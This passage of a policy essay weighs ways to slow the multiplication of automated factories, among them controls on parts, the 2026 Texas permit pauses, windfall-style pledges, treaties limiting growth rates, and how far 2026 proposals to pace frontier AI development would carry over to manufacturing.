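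Even a limit that smugglers partly evade can slow the growth of factories a great deal. Suppose a country has a million robots and could double them in a year, but suppliers will deliver controllers for only 200,000 more. The number of robots then grows by 20% instead of 100%, or by 30% if smugglers bring in another 100,000 controllers. If both supplies keep growing in proportion to the number of robots, that number doubles every 2.6 years, compared with 3.8 years without smuggling and one year without any limit. Bostrom similarly argued that imperfect rules may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but that a single escape of a destructive free-living replicator could be fatal.

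Limits on advanced chips would affect the AI that directs robots more than the robots' bodies. Motor controllers can use older chips, which many firms make, including firms in China. A limit on robots would therefore also have to cover other parts, such as precision gearboxes, which new suppliers can start making more easily than advanced chips.

Restrictions also give buyers a reason to make the parts themselves, and the limit stops working once they succeed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries, to prevent any one of them from gaining too much power. Any of these countries could stop production if each carried out a different essential step, but not if each built the whole chain.

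Buterin suggested a more direct control in 2025. Large AI computers would contain a chip that lets them keep running only if several international bodies sign an authorization every week. This could stop machines that owners had already bought, which an export ban cannot do. But it would work only on computers with the chip, and anyone who gained control of the signatures could shut them all down.

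### Permits for land and power

A factory needs land and usually a grid connection, so a local authority can delay it by refusing either. A government can also stop grid approvals quickly. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to stop approving connections for data centres until they had finished an audit (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*).

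ERCOT acted on the same day, 3 August. It suspended its first group study of large power users and stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines that draw 75 megawatts or more. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the queue held more than 1,800 projects that month, about 90% of them data centres. Together they had asked for over 474 gigawatts, while the record demand on the Texas grid was a little over 90. Many of these projects would never have gone ahead, so the pause stopped far less construction than one might expect from the size of the queue.

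In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that some construction permits went through anyway. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, so staff had to review paper applications. It resumed normal reviews by 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT's full findings were due. The pause on grid connections was a separate order, and National Law Review found no public sign as of 28 November that it had ended.

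The pause applied only to new connections on one grid. It left existing data centres running and did not cover factories. Even if it had covered them, a site with fewer than 25,000 Autofacs, the miniature machine shops that Feynman proposed, would have drawn less than 75 megawatts. Developers could also avoid the grid. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the projects going ahead have their own power, including a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid.

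Abbott's concerns were the grid, water and the effect on neighbourhoods, not existential risk. Local problems like these may give people a stronger reason to object to a factory than a danger shared by the whole world. Opposition to data centres came from both Democrats and Republicans, and in November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until lawmakers passed new rules. But local opposition can push a project into the next state, and a government that wants the investment can overrule local objections.

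### Promises about the surplus

Before they become rich, owners could promise to spend part of their output on safety work. A company could write the promise into its charter or a contract, and a government could pass a tax that takes effect when automated output reaches a certain level. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would agree in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by agreeing.

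The definition of the surplus matters a great deal. A promise to share whatever cash remains after investment produces nothing while the owner reinvests everything. A promise to spend 2% of output pays from the first day. In the earlier example of American manufacturers who reinvest all their output, it would lower growth from 40% to

0.98 × 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.39 a year,

and lengthen the 1.7-year doubling time by about two weeks. After ten years, a rival that spent nothing on safety would have only about 10% more capital.

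Existing proposals are mostly about sharing income. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger safety net among Anthropic's ideas for dealing with economic disruption. These might keep power and wealth more widely spread, but they do not reserve money for vaccine plants or research on controlling AI.

The owner could also break the promise. Courts could not easily enforce a contract against a company that had become more powerful than the government. Regular payments into a fund that the owner does not control would help, because the fund would keep what it had already received. The fund could also buy equipment early, while the owner still depended on others.

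### An agreed growth rate

Governments could agree to limit how fast automated industry grows in each country. They would need a quantity that inspectors can measure. Electricity production, which Binder uses to measure the economy's size, would be a reasonable choice because large power stations are hard to hide. Inspectors could check it against robot numbers or chip purchases. The largest industrial countries would have to join, since a limit that left out the United States or China would cover too little of the world's industry.

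The fairest rate would be hard to choose. If every country grows by 10% a year, a country with a tenth of another's output per person stays at a tenth. Poorer countries would probably demand a higher limit, and richer ones might fear that the poorer ones would use the extra capacity to build weapons.

Another problem is that a country could secretly expand faster than agreed. Suppose most countries keep to 10% growth a year, while one that starts with a tenth of their combined industry doubles its industry every year. It would catch up with them in just under four years. Its industry would have to grow 14-fold in that time, which should be visible in satellite images and trade records. The other governments would still have to agree on a response while the cheating country kept growing.

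Some countries might never sign a treaty. Bostrom warned that bargaining could make it impossible to pay every reluctant government to join, even if a treaty would benefit them all. He thought other countries should be ready to use force as a last resort if the replicators could destroy the biosphere. That argument is much weaker for ordinary factories, because one country's robot boom would not kill everyone by itself, and bombing its factories could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent.

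### "Someone would say yes"

Binder's doubts about a lasting ban apply to all of these limits. Any country that allowed the machines would become far richer than the others within a few years, so the temptation would never go away and, as he puts it, "Someone would say yes." *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues in a footnote that a country that waived permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry.

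Even if 99% of the world's economy follows the rule, the other 1% can defeat its purpose. If a country with 1% of world output doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year, it will produce as much as everyone else combined after about seven years.

However, such a country would at first have to buy chips, machine tools and robots from abroad before it could make its own, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. Davidson estimated that even a leading country might lose two-thirds of its output if it had to replace foreign suppliers, and a small one would probably lose more. This reply is strongest in the early years and fails once the country can supply itself.

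The expansion would also be easy to see. In the example, the country's industry grows about 120-fold. If its electricity use grew by the same factor, from 1% of the world's total, it would need about 37,500 terawatt-hours a year, more than the whole world produces now. Solar farms generating that much at an average of 10 watts per square metre would cover about 430,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden. By Bostrom's test, factories are among the easier things to regulate, because they are large and inspectors can identify them.

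The remaining countries would also share an interest in preventing any one country from outgrowing the rest, so they might each agree to limit their own growth if the others did the same. Like the treaties that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, such an agreement works best before any country has a clear lead, since a likely winner may prefer to block its rivals' access to the technology.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industry. Such governments may find it easier to clear land and ignore local objections. If so, limits that depend on permits would slow democracies more than their rivals, and a democracy would have good reason to insist on an international agreement before accepting such limits.

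These replies show that Binder's objection is not decisive, but they depend on countries acting early. A few suppliers can stop a country that has just started building an automated industry. Once it has completed its own supply chain, other countries would have to rely on persuasion or force.

### Calls to pace AI development in 2026

Similar arguments about competition already appear in the debate about AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI systems able to automate AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

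In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
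3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. That was a notable change, but slowing down is harder than endorsing it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had also pointed out in June that companies that agree to slow down together could break competition law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

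OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Six companies also signed a White House accord on safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

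On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposed speed limit would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he proposed no values for the thresholds.

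Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praised the promise to admit outside evaluators but wrote that companies were not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

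On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. But by early December, both companies' plans for binding limits were still proposals.

### How much would carry over to factories

None of these proposals would limit how quickly factories multiply. The July statement concerns automated AI development, and Amodei's September essay lists much faster economic growth among AI's benefits. Slower AI progress would still affect factories indirectly, because rapid industrial growth depends on AI that can replace human workers. A two-year delay would give people more time to install filters and train inspectors, but if the machines could double in number every year, they would still do so once the delay ended.

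Several of the methods have an equivalent in manufacturing:

| Proposal for AI | Equivalent for factories | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Inspectors inside automated plants | There are far more sites |
| Capability thresholds | Limits on output made without workers | Owners can split production between plants |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | A wait before a new machine makes copies | Growth does not require new designs |
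| Controls on AI chips | Controls on chips, gearboxes and machine tools | More countries make the parts |

It makes sense to test each new AI model before using it, because the danger comes mainly from abilities that earlier models lacked. But an industrial boom can consist of identical copies of a machine that inspectors approved years ago, so a waiting period that applied only to new designs would hardly slow it. If every new Autofac had to wait 90 days before making its first copy, and made one copy at a time after that, an owner who started with one machine would have 18 after a year instead of 1,024. Enforcing such a rule, however, would mean tracking every machine.

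Competition between countries may also be harder to manage in manufacturing than in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, their followers would have less to copy, so the United States would probably keep part of its lead. But a country can build more of a robot it already knows how to make without copying anyone. China also installs about half of the world's new industrial robots, so the United States could lose much more ground by slowing down in manufacturing than by slowing down in AI.

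Competition law would also be a greater obstacle. Manufacturers who agreed to make fewer goods would look like a cartel trying to raise prices, whatever their reasons. Governments would therefore almost certainly have to impose any limit on factory growth.
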